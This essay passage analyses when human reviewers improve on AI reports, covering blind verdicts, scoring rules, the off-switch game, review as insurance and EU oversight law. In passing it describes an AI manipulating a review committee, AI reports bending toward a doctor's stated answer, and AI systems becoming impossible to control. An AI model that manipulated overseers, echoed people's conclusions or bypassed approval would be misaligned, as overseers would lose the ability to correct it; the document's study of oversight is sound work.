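With web search, the best division of work is only negligibly better than full automation, even though people still decide about one statement in seven. Most of those statements are near the edge of the range in which people do better than the AI, so giving them to people helps little. Human checks probably aren't worthwhile if each takes appreciable time or money. Giving people the final say on everything would now lower accuracy by more than three points.

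The estimate assumes that people respond to a given probability from Sol exactly as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. This may overstate how well people would do, because statements that a model still has trouble judging with web search are probably harder for people too. It may also understate how well they would do, if people would learn to rely more on a better AI. Sol's stated probabilities were often rounded, which loses some information. When the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors, the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them, so Sol's true accuracy is probably well above 86%.

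Models stronger than Sol have appeared since, and they have probably further reduced the value of a human check on this task. But the participants were laypeople searching the same web as the AI, so they had little chance of finding private evidence. An engineer who has heard about Friday's switch-off has such evidence, and even a better model will lack it unless somebody supplies it.

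## Designing review so that the reviewer supplies evidence the AI lacks

The engineer in the billing example learned about Friday's switch-off by chance, over lunch. A company that wants this kind of evidence regularly has to work out where it comes from and make collecting it part of the reviewer's job.

### Finding sources the AI hasn't used

The company can start by listing everything the AI could read when it made its report, such as files, logs and support tickets. Reviewers should spend most of their time on what isn't on the list. For a billing change, that might mean calling the payments provider, asking an accountant which customers have unusual contracts, or trying a payment on a real card terminal. The company can also ask, for each past defect that got through, who already knew something that would have exposed it.

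Some evidence is hard to write down, such as a patient's reaction to touch, which a doctor notices but can't easily enter into a model (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024, *Tractable Agreement Protocols*). But when the AI could read a source itself, giving it access usually takes less work than having a person relay the information. With access to the provider's announcements, the AI would have known about Friday for every change, not only for those reviewed by an engineer who had been at that lunch.

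Reviewers also need time. In the pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* measured how much weight people gave to their own earlier estimate and to the AI's. The weights were 0.57 and 0.41 without time pressure and 0.50 and 0.48 with it, so hurried reviewers contributed less of their own judgment. An engineer with two minutes per change also has no time to call the provider, so a company with a fixed budget may do better to have engineers review fewer changes and spend longer on each.

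### Recording the verdict first

Earlier sections used the blind verdict to measure what a reviewer adds. Experiments suggest that making it a permanent part of review also protects the reviewer's evidence from the AI's influence, but they show that doing so has drawbacks.

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) asked trainee teachers to choose a teaching plan and a reason for it in each of 12 classroom scenarios. Half of the AI's recommendations were misleading. In those scenarios, trainees who answered before seeing the recommendation, and could then revise, had odds of a correct final answer 1.9 times those of trainees who saw it first. When the recommendation was good, their odds were 0.82 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance.

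Blind verdicts look better when tested with an AI that misleads people half the time than they would with a good AI. Suppose people who see the AI's answer first are right 40% of the time when it is wrong and 80% of the time when it is right. Yan's odds ratios, taken at face value, would change these figures to 56% and 77% for people who decide first. Deciding first would gain 16 points on the AI's errors and lose about 3 on its correct answers, so it would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about one time in six. The loss may not be real, but a company with a very accurate AI can't assume it is zero.

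Experienced professionals show a similar pattern. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 kinds of finding in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and 11 saw the AI's from the start. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who had decided first agreed 65% of the time, and the others agreed 71% of the time. Overall accuracy was nearly the same for the two groups, at 90% and 91%, and the AI alone reached 94%.

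Deciding first took no extra time in that study, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But people who decided first rarely changed their minds. They revised only 70 of 10,560 judgments, which was about 5% of the judgments that conflicted with the AI's. They also rated the AI as less useful.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) ran a trial of a customised version of GPT-4 with 70 doctors. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on difficult cases and those who worked alone first scored 82%, but the difference wasn't significant. Both groups beat the 75% that doctors scored with conventional resources, but neither beat the AI alone. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for treatment, the AI-first group scored about 9 points higher. Working alone first took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and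 a half among doctors who followed the instructions.

A blind verdict preserves the reviewer's information, but the reviewer may then make poor use of the AI's. A company can avoid this by having software combine the verdict with the AI's report, using the statistical rule from the previous section. The result then doesn't depend on whether the reviewer is willing to change the verdict.

The AI also has to report before it sees the reviewer's verdict. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them and in 3% when it hadn't. Newer models may follow such an instruction better, but the company can avoid relying on it by saving the AI's report before anyone enters a verdict.

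### Why observations are worth more than probabilities

The earlier example of cents and dollars works like two fair coin flips. The AI sees one flip, the engineer sees the other, and the change is defective exactly when the flips differ. Each honestly reports a 50% chance of a defect however their own coin landed, so they learn nothing from exchanging probabilities. They could determine whether the change is defective by telling each other how their coins landed.

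The news about Friday works the same way. The switch-off matters only if the new code calls the old interface, so an engineer who has heard the news but overlooked the call has no reason to raise their estimate. Neither does an AI that has found the call but lacks the news. The company learns nothing if it asks the engineer only for a probability, but if it asks what the engineer knows that might not be in the files, the engineer can mention the switch-off and the AI can connect it to the call.

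Probabilities are enough when the two clues are independent given the outcome, because anyone who knows the base rate can then recover the two likelihood ratios and multiply them, as in the previous section. The coin flips aren't independent in this way, because once you know that they differ, you can infer either one from the other.

A review form should ask what the reviewer observed, where they learned it and how someone else could check it. It should ask for this before the verdict, since people can easily invent reasons for a decision they have already made. Observations are also easier to verify than probability estimates, because a colleague can check them with the original source.

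### Exchanging estimates until they agree

The coin example is also a good test of the well-known idea that two reasonable people who keep comparing their opinions should end up agreeing. Robert Aumann proved a version of this idea in 1976. If two people start with the same prior, update it correctly on different evidence, and have common knowledge of their current probabilities, then those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows, and so on. Later researchers showed that people can reach common knowledge by taking turns stating their probabilities.

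For example, the change under review could be any of nine, all equally likely, of which numbers 3 and 4 are defective. The AI can tell only whether the change is in the group 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. The engineer can tell only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or is number 9. Both know all of this. The change is in fact number 1.

1. The AI says 1/3, so the engineer can rule out 7–9.
2. The engineer, who knows that the change is in 1–4, says 1/2.
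3. If the AI were looking at the group 4–6, this answer would tell it that the change was number 4, and it would say 100%. It says 1/3 again.
4. The engineer concludes that the change is in 1–3, and also says 1/3.

They would have got the same answer by pooling what they knew. With the coins, however, they agree on 50% from the start, which satisfies the theorem even though they have pooled no information.

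An engineer and an AI don't share a prior, and neither updates perfectly. Collina and colleagues therefore replace the assumptions of a shared prior and perfect updating with a condition they call *conversation calibration*. The model is conversation-calibrated if, for every h and r, the outcome occurs in a share r of the cases in which the person has just said h and the model replies r. This is the redundancy condition from earlier, because the person's last number adds no information once the model has replied. The person has to meet the same condition with respect to the model.

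If both do, they agree to within ε in all but a share δ of cases after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds, and their final predictions have a lower squared error than either party's first ones. Software can make any existing model approximately meet the condition, but the company can only hope that the engineer meets it. The limit is also very loose. To agree within 5 percentage points in 90% of cases, the two could need up to 4,000 rounds. Real conversations may be far shorter, but this isn't guaranteed. If the parties exchange recommended actions instead of probabilities, the limit falls to 1/(εδ), where ε is now a difference in expected payoff, or 200 rounds with the same values.

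*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a conversation pools the parties' information, as well as producing agreement, under a "weak learning" condition. The condition is that whenever the combined information can beat a constant guess, at least one party's own information can too, if only slightly. The coins fail this test because together they determine the answer but neither alone beats 50%. When the condition holds, exchanging predictions can do as well as the best model, from a chosen class, that sees both parties' information. The result covers linear models, in which the effects of different clues add up.

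These protocols are most useful when one side has evidence it can't pass on, such as a doctor's impression of a patient's mood or smell. An engineer and an AI that can both read English should exchange the facts instead.

### What to show the reviewer

The AI can also pass its findings to the reviewer, and how it does so affects how well the reviewer judges. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. A fact-checking AI searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of those judgments that agreed. The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for the majority of several raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters' majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people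 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried nine ways of showing the AI's work to new groups of raters. These are the results for individual raters on the 280 uncertain sentences, for two of the displays and for no help at all:

| What raters saw | All sentences | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
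| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and judgments | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the AI's own accuracy.)

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgments did very well when it was right and much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Also showing them the AI's confidence didn't prevent this. Raters over-relied on the AI too when they saw its judgments and confidence without its reasoning. The quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, probably because raters still had to reach their own conclusion. Raters who saw two AI arguments for opposite answers didn't over-rely on either, but at 64.9% they were no more accurate than unaided raters.

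In a follow-up with the evidence display, the majority vote of about six raters was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of this gain, because people from earlier rounds could take part again, whereas the 89.3% came from the first round. The researchers also chose the 62% limit using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy.

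Practice changed the results in a later wave. Unaided individuals judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Sending the uncertain sentences to people still helped, bringing overall accuracy to 90.3%, but the evidence display no longer made a significant difference. The fullest display, with evidence, reasoning, judgments and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. A company should therefore test a display on its own reviewers, and test it again when they have more experience.

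Explanations can draw people towards the AI's answer even when they add little. In the house-price experiment, Guo and colleagues found that a standard explanation, which shows how much each feature contributed to the AI's estimate, tended to do this. An explanation that highlighted what the AI could add to the person's own judgment did not.

The AI's reasons may still help a reviewer notice inconsistencies. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment on loans that varied whether evaluators could see the main signals behind an algorithm's recommendation. Overrides helped mainly when evaluators had noticed the algorithm contradicting itself, and too much disagreement made decisions worse. In the billing example, an engineer should object if the AI says the change affects no outside service but also lists a call to the payments provider.

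### Asking about the parts that people judge best

A reviewer with ten minutes can't examine everything, so the company should choose its questions carefully. *When Should Humans Step In?* proposes a method for this. The AI assesses every factor that bears on a decision, and a rule selects the few on which to ask a person. In the simplest linear case, where the AI's remaining uncertainties about the factors are unrelated, the value of asking about a factor is

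value = (weight of the factor in the decision)² × (variance that remains after the AI's assessment)

Suppose a change's risk score depends on whether the code meets its specification, with a weight of 3, and on whether outside services will keep working, with a weight of 2. The AI can read the specification, so its estimate of the first factor has a variance of only 0.02. It knows little about outside services, so its estimate of the second has a variance of 0.20. Asking the engineer about the specification would reduce the squared error of the score by 9 × 0.02 = 0.18. Asking about outside services would reduce it by 4 × 0.20 = 0.80, more than four times as much, even though that factor has less weight.

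The study applied its method to about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and split each review into ten aspects. With only 20–30% of the human assessments, the method predicted the final scores about as well as it did with all of them. Because the final scores also came from human reviewers, the result shows how few assessments are needed to predict reviewers' opinions, but not whether those opinions are correct.

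A method like this depends on knowing where the AI is weak. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, GPT-5-mini, on questions from nine datasets. The model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. Using its confidence to decide which questions to leave to people raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The potential gain was also small, since people were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of the questions.

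Xu and colleagues then took the questions on which the model was least confident and tried two ways of helping people answer them. Showing people the model's two likeliest answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions, not from catching mistakes. The other method split each question into smaller ones, asked people about those where the model was unsure, and had the model combine the answers. This raised accuracy by 10 to 25 points on three datasets, though each result rests on no more than about 30 questions. It did not improve the detection of deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI in it was deceiving anyone. The same could happen in code review if the engineer answers ten narrow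 questions and nobody asks whether the change makes sense as a whole.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) gives a more encouraging example. It studies court rulings against people who never responded to a lawsuit, where the reviewer has to check a list of legal requirements. Unaided reviewers did worse than the AI on every requirement, but with its help they did better than the AI on most of them. They caught most of its mistakes. On each requirement, though, they followed a few wrong recommendations in cases that unaided reviewers had got right.

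### Paying for improvement on the report

Jain and colleagues also tried paying for accuracy. Raters who got at least 80% of their answers right received a bonus equal to their hourly pay. The bonus didn't reduce over-reliance on the AI's reasoning and judgments. A rater can earn this kind of bonus by copying an accurate AI.

The company could instead pay for the improvement on the report. Let r be the report and q the reviewer's revised probability of a defect. Under a logarithmic rule, the reviewer receives

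- ln(q / r) if the change turns out to be defective, and
- ln((1 − q) / (1 − r)) if it turns out to be sound.

A reviewer who copies the report (q = r) always earns zero. Any other reviewer does best on average by stating their true probability, because the logarithmic rule is a proper scoring rule and subtracting the report's score doesn't change the incentive if the report is already fixed.

Reviewer A, whose flags raise a 10% chance of a defect to 40% and whose approvals lower it to 4.7%, would earn the following:

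| A's verdict | Outcome | Share of changes | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Defective | 6% | +1.39 |
| Flag | Sound | 9% | −0.41 |
| Approve | Defective | 4% | −0.75 |
| Approve | Sound | 81% | +0.057 |

The average is 0.063 per change, which is the 0.09 bits by which A's verdict reduces uncertainty, converted to nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Reviewer B's flags carry no information, so B would lose an average of 0.054 per change by stating the same probabilities as A. B's best option is to copy the report, which earns nothing.

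The rule has practical problems. If a review takes effort worth $6 to A, the company has to pay about $95 per unit to make the review worthwhile. A single review could then earn A $132 or cost A $72. Few employees would accept that risk, so the company would need to add a salary and settle the bonus over many cases. It should also limit how extreme a stated probability can be, because someone who states 0% and is wrong owes an infinite amount.

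A miscalibrated report would let reviewers earn money without reading the changes. If 20% of the changes reported at 10% are defective, a reviewer who always answers 20% for them earns 0.044 per change, about 70% of A's pay. The company should correct the report first and measure improvement from the corrected number.

The rule also pays for information even when it doesn't affect a decision. For example, Reviewer A would earn more on changes with a report of 50%, though the company should block all of those changes anyway. If the company only wants better release decisions, it could instead pay reviewers based on how much they reduce its losses.

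Clues that matter only in combination are harder to reward. Suppose two engineers have each seen one of the coin flips, and each earns money when the shared probability improves. The first to reveal a flip leaves the probability at 50% and earns nothing. The second then knows the answer and earns ln 2, or 0.69. So each has a reason to wait for the other to go first. Paying them jointly would remove that reason, though it would also let one benefit from the other's work.

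### Using a colleague's verdict when the outcome stays unknown

All these payments depend on outcomes. If finding the truth is expensive but possible, the company can investigate a random sample of cases and pay only on those, at a higher rate. Planted errors also have known answers, but they cover only the kinds of error that somebody thought of.

If nobody can ever establish the truth, the company can use *peer prediction*, which pays reviewers based on how well their verdicts match a colleague's. Paying for simple agreement would reward two engineers who approve everything. One remedy is to pay 1 if the two verdicts on a change match and 0 if they don't, then subtract the fraction of other changes on which the colleague gives the reviewer's verdict.

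Suppose two reviewers are both as good as A, and their errors are independent given the outcome. Each flags 15% of the changes in the 10% band. They agree on 79% of changes, but would agree on 74.5% if their verdicts were unrelated, so each scores the difference, 0.045 per change. A reviewer who approves everything scores 0.85 − 0.85 = 0, and one who flags at random also scores 0. Agreement has to be compared with chance within a single confidence band, because otherwise two reviewers who both copy the AI will agree more often than chance and be rewarded for it.

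The method doesn't distinguish shared knowledge from a shared habit. If half of the changes involve tax code and both engineers flag exactly those, they agree on every change, when chance alone would make them agree on half. Each earns 0.50 per change, 11 times as much as the two good reviewers, even if tax changes are no more likely to be defective than others.

Worse, peer prediction can penalize a reviewer for acting on private evidence. Suppose one engineer has heard about Friday and the colleague hasn't. The change looks sound to the colleague, who flags only 10% of such changes. The informed engineer expects to earn 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05 for flagging the change and 0.90 − 0.85 = +0.05 for approving it. So the scheme may help keep people attentive when they all look at the same material, but it's a poor way to reward someone for finding what nobody else has seen. To reward such findings,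 the company needs observations that someone can verify.

### Adding reviewers

A second reviewer helps most if the two reviewers don't influence each other. Independent errors partly cancel out, which is why the majority verdict of Jain and colleagues' raters was more accurate than individual verdicts. In the follow-up with the evidence display, individuals were about nine percentage points less accurate than the majority on the uncertain sentences. Reviewers should therefore record their verdicts before they see each other's.

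The gain from a second engineer can still be small. Reviewer A approves 850 of the 1,000 changes in the 10% band, and 40 of those are defective. If a second reviewer is exactly as good and makes independent errors, they will flag 24 of these defects and 81 sound changes. With the same losses as before, the second reviewer saves 78 units, or 0.09 per review, compared with 0.42 for the first. If a review costs 0.3 units, as in the previous section, the company should use only one reviewer.

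A second reviewer with different sources would be worth more. If a colleague from customer support could recognise all 40 defects that A missed, with the same rate of false alarms, the second review would save 238 units, or 0.28 per review, which almost covers its cost. The company should therefore choose a second reviewer who knows different things, even if that person is less accurate alone.

The company also needs a rule for when reviewers disagree. If one of two reviewers as good as A flags a change and the other approves it, the chance of a defect is 23%, above the 17% threshold. If the company blocked only the changes that both reviewers flag, it would release these disputed changes, and the total loss would be 658 units, compared with 580 for A working alone.

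### Sending observations back to the AI

Once a reviewer supplies a new fact, the AI can often work out its consequences faster than a person can. After the engineer reports Friday's switch-off of the old interface, the AI can search the whole codebase for calls to it and issue a new report. Other changes in the queue may need new reports too.

The company should send the AI the engineer's observation without the engineer's verdict. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's diagnoses moved towards the doctor's when it could see what the doctor had concluded. If the same happened here, a new report that only repeated the engineer's verdict would look like independent confirmation. The company can test whether the AI is too easily swayed by adding a true but irrelevant observation to old cases, such as a switch-off that affects a different product. The report should hardly change. The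 new reports also need their own calibration check, because an AI can be calibrated on the original files and still overreact to what a person tells it.

If the same kind of observation keeps proving useful, the company should give the AI direct access to its source, though this makes the reviewer less useful. Suppose 30 of the 60 defects that A catches in the 10% band involve announcements from the provider. Once the AI reads the announcements itself, it reports a much higher probability of a defect for those 30 changes, and they leave the band. Of the 970 changes that remain, 70 are defective. If A still flags the other 30 defects and the same 90 sound changes, A's verdicts save 120 units instead of 420. At 0.3 units per review, reviewing the 970 changes takes 291 units, which is more than the verdicts now save.

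If the announcements accounted for 45 of the 60 defects, only 15 of A's 105 remaining flags would be right. That is 14%, below the threshold, so the company should ignore A's flags in this band. The blind verdicts and outcomes that once showed A's value would describe an AI the company no longer uses. The company therefore has to repeat the measurement whenever the AI gets a new source of information, not only when the model changes. It can then send A to look for evidence the AI still lacks.

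## Reasons to keep a reviewer who does not improve predictions

If the AI eventually gets access to every source reviewer A could consult, and A's verdicts no longer improve on its reports, the company may still have good reasons to involve a person. But most of those reasons support something other than having that person approve every case.

### When someone's preference is the right answer

Whether invoices should list every item or only a total depends on what somebody wants, for example the finance director, unlike whether a billing change causes an outage. If the AI reports an 80% chance that the director prefers itemised invoices, the director's answer moves that figure to 100% or 0%. Here the outcome Y and the verdict H are both the director's choice, so the verdict can be redundant only if the AI was already certain and right.

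Asking still takes the director's time. If using the wrong format is 10 times as bad as asking, the AI should ask only when its best guess has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. As the AI gets better at predicting the director's choices, it will have less reason to ask.

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that humans will need to keep confirming that AI systems act in line with human values, because humans are by definition the source of information about those values. A commenter on the forum LessWrong accepted that but replied that a committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, so a good enough AI could predict its response. The AI could use that prediction as feedback without the committee ever meeting. The commenter added that real committees are also easier for an AI to manipulate.

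Sophie Bridgers, replying for the DeepMind researchers, asked how anyone would know that the predictions were accurate. Some human input is needed to check them, and because values change, someone has to repeat the check. The researchers conceded that human input could be more limited once an AI had passed the check, and said their argument was mainly about training, evaluation and monitoring, not real-time decisions.

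That is a good reason to test the AI's predictions against real choices, but a weak reason to approve every case. Once the AI has correctly predicted 59 of the director's choices in a row, enough to show an error rate below 5%, the company can let it choose the format and repeat the test from time to time.

A reviewer who doesn't improve predictions is still needed when a decision requires their permission. A 99% chance that a patient would consent to an operation isn't consent, so the patient still has to be asked. This reason applies only when the reviewer is the person whose permission is required. An engineer who approves an invoice format on the director's behalf is only predicting what the director wants, and the AI may do that better.

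### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when an AI that wants what a person wants should let that person stop it. The AI can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or stop it. The person knows how much the action is worth to them, and the AI has only a probability distribution over that value, U. Switching off is worth zero, so

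gain from waiting = average of (chance that the person allows the action × U) − the larger of (average U) and 0

Suppose the AI could merge each customer's monthly invoices into one. This is worth 10 units if the director wants it and costs 20 if not. The table shows the average payoff for three levels of confidence that the director wants the merger:

| AI's confidence | Acts at once | Waits, director never errs | Waits, director errs 20% of the time |
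|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 4.4 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

When the AI is 70% sure, waiting gains 6 units with a director who never errs and 3.4 with one who sometimes does. At 95%, waiting gains 1 unit with the perfect director and loses 1.1 with the fallible one. If the AI is rightly certain, waiting gains nothing with the perfect director and loses 2 units with the fallible one. As an example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

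For the case where the AI's belief about U follows a normal distribution, they derive a formula that separates the two effects:

gain from waiting = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the AI's belief, s is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and c is the chance that the person overrules the AI's best guess. If the person's verdict is unrelated to the value of the action, s is zero and each overruling loses value on average. In the invoice example at 95% confidence, someone who stopped 15% of proposals at random, as reviewer B does within a confidence band, would lose about 1.3 units per proposal.

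*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error and shows that the AI's best choice depends on only five statistics.

This works only if the AI's confidence is justified. If an AI is certain that the director wants the merger when the true chance is 70%, it will act at once and gain 1 unit on average, when waiting could have gained 7. But an AI that is less confident than its evidence warrants will pass up or delay useful actions. In a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the AI produced the most value when it was as uncertain as its evidence justified.

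### A person who knows nothing more than the AI

The director in that game knows something the AI doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. They call the human's observations *redundant* if the AI's own observations already contain all the information they carry about the situation, which is essentially the second assumption of the earlier proof. They prove that the AI then has an optimal policy in which it never waits for the human. If the AI's observations are redundant instead, it has an optimal policy in which it always waits.

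When a human and an AI each know something the other doesn't, the best policy can be surprising. In one example, an AI has code that will delete some files. The human knows the operating system version, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
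| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for approval, the human does best by allowing the code only on version 2.0, for an average of 1 unit. Under the optimal policy, the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, which raises the average to 1.75. The human can't see the type of code, so a rule that works for modern code would allow legacy code on the wrong version. If the human could tell the AI the version number, the average would rise to 2. A reviewer with relevant knowledge may therefore be worth bypassing if the reviewer can only answer yes or no.

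Garber and colleagues also show that when the human has more information, the optimal policy can have the AI wait less often. A company therefore can't assume that a better-informed reviewer will be consulted more often.

These results assume that the AI has the same goals as the human. Under that assumption, they give no reason to keep case-by-case approval by an engineer who has no private evidence and isn't the person whose preferences count. If the AI might have different goals or be broken, a reviewer can be useful for another reason.

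### Review as insurance

Review can be worth paying for even if it is redundant in every ordinary month, just as a household can reasonably pay for fire insurance every year without having a fire.

Suppose the company releases 1,000 changes a month. In 2% of months, something goes badly wrong with the AI. For example, it may lose access to the test results and go on reporting low risks. An extra 300 defects then go live, at 10 units each, for a loss of 3,000. An engineer carefully examines 50 randomly chosen changes a month, which costs 15 units. In a bad month, the engineer has a 50% chance of noticing in time to prevent 80% of the loss. The expected saving is

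0.02 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 3,000 = 24 units a month

If occasional false alarms cost 2 units a month, the company comes out 7 units ahead. Reviewing all 1,000 changes would cost 300 units. Losses from bad months average only 60 units a month, so full review would cost more than it saved even if the engineer prevented all of those defects. In this example, insurance justifies reviewing a small sample of changes, but not all of them.

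The engineer's record may not show this benefit for years. If the chance of a bad month is 2%, there is a 48% chance of going three years without one, during which the engineer's verdicts will look worthless. The company can't learn the 2% from a short record either. But it can calculate that the arrangement breaks even if bad months come about once in six years, and then consider whether failures are likely to be more frequent than that. Assuming a rate of at least one in six years seems reasonable for an AI that changes every few months, because calibration can fail badly outside the conditions of a test.

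The engineer works as insurance only if they don't fail at the same time as the AI. If they look at the same test dashboard, the fault that misled the AI may mislead them too. If that happens in half of the bad months, the chance that they notice a problem falls to 25% and the saving falls to 12 units, less than the arrangement's cost of 17. The engineer should therefore run the changes independently, or watch complaints and outages, instead of checking the AI's reasoning against the AI's data.

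A serious objection to these reasons is that reviewers who never find a problem lose the ability to spot one. Anthropic's testers caught fewer planted commands late in a session than early on, and years of uneventful approvals could easily cause a larger decline. In the example, the engineer has to notice at least 35% of bad months for the policy to be worthwhile. Lange argues, plausibly but without measurements, that people are less likely to lose their expertise if they weigh the AI's output against their own reasons instead of replacing those reasons with it.

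The company can measure this protection by cutting the AI off from the test results for a day in a test environment and seeing whether the engineer notices. If the engineer repeatedly fails to notice, the company should stop paying for this protection or find a different kind, such as an automatic alarm on the outage rate. Reviewers may also keep their skills better if they regularly do some of the work without the AI.

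### What European law requires

Some organisations have to keep a person involved even if that person doesn't improve predictions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, covers high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or job applicants. The company that develops such a system must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and halt the system with a "stop" button or similar control.

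Article 14 also names automation bias, and requires providers to make it possible for overseers to keep in mind that people may end up "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. But an engineer can understand automation bias and still have no evidence beyond what the AI already has. Awareness also doesn't help with double counting, where the reviewer relies on the AI in the wrong way, not simply too much.

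For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, Article 14 also bars the deployer, the organisation using the system, from acting on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can exempt uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that the requirement is disproportionate. If both people see the AI's match before judging for themselves, they may still make the same mistake as the AI.

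These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

It will be hard to tell whether an organisation has complied in substance. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and that the awareness requirement will be difficult to enforce. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides whether a reviewer gets two minutes per case or twenty. Yorke analysed 37 UK and EU policy documents and found that both sets call for testing and human oversight, but don't consistently call for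 organisations to report errors that different configurations share, or how cases reach a reviewer.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

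After the SCHUFA ruling, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a company that tries to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve whatever the AI recommends is taking a risk. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. But according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the agency wouldn't have to explain the score and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to do so.

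If an AI's report is calibrated and the reviewer has nothing to add, a sensible reviewer will follow it almost every time. That same pattern brought SCHUFA's scores under Article 22. The Court set no percentage of disagreement that would make a decision human, and overturning cases at random to look independent would be perverse. The honest options are to give the reviewer something to contribute or to treat the decision as automated and provide the safeguards. A separate reform proposal would have weakened Article 22, but according to *The Digital Omnibus*, an article by the digital rights network EDRi, a first compromise draft among member states left that change out.

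### Who gets the blame

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, objects to laws that rely on human oversight. In Yorke's summary, such policies often rest on assumptions about reviewers' abilities that need empirical support. Green also argues that oversight that exists only on paper does harm, because it makes flawed systems look acceptable, so agencies adopt systems they should have rejected, and because it shifts the blame for mistakes from the agency and the vendor to the person who clicked "approve".

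The billing example shows how unfair this can be. The company is right to release changes with a reported defect risk of 10%. But an engineer with no private evidence who signs 1,000 of them will have approved about 100 defective changes that nobody could have told apart from the sound ones. Those defects follow from the release threshold and the choice of AI, so the managers who chose them should answer for the results. The engineer should answer only for things they could have done differently, such as ignoring the news about Friday's switch-off.

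Defenders of oversight can reply that removing the reviewer doesn't repair a flawed system either, and may leave the people the system harms with nobody to turn to. They can also say that Green objects to bad oversight, and that Article 14 requires the overseer to have the means to intervene. Lange argues, on grounds of evidence instead of morality, that people should keep weighing their own reasons because the AI may not have considered them.

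The last reply works for a reviewer who has such reasons, and the first supports a right of appeal more than it supports requiring a reviewer to sign off on every case. The distinction between good and bad oversight is fair, but an organisation can't claim that its oversight is good without measuring it. Green proposes that agencies should have to show that an algorithm is appropriate, and that the planned oversight works, before they adopt it. Agencies can get much of that evidence by planting errors and collecting blind verdicts. If the results show that reviewers neither catch errors nor add information, the agency should have to justify the algorithm without citing human review.

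### Handing decisions to AI outright

If reviewers add so little, it may be better to let AI systems decide. Two recent essays support this under certain conditions, for decisions much larger than code releases.

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers letting AI systems do nearly all the work of developing their successors, managing the risks and setting strategy. It argues that human labour will become too slow to compete and that sufficiently capable systems will be impossible to control, so people may have to trust them. It also argues that doing this in a rush would be very dangerous, and that more time for safety work would be much better.

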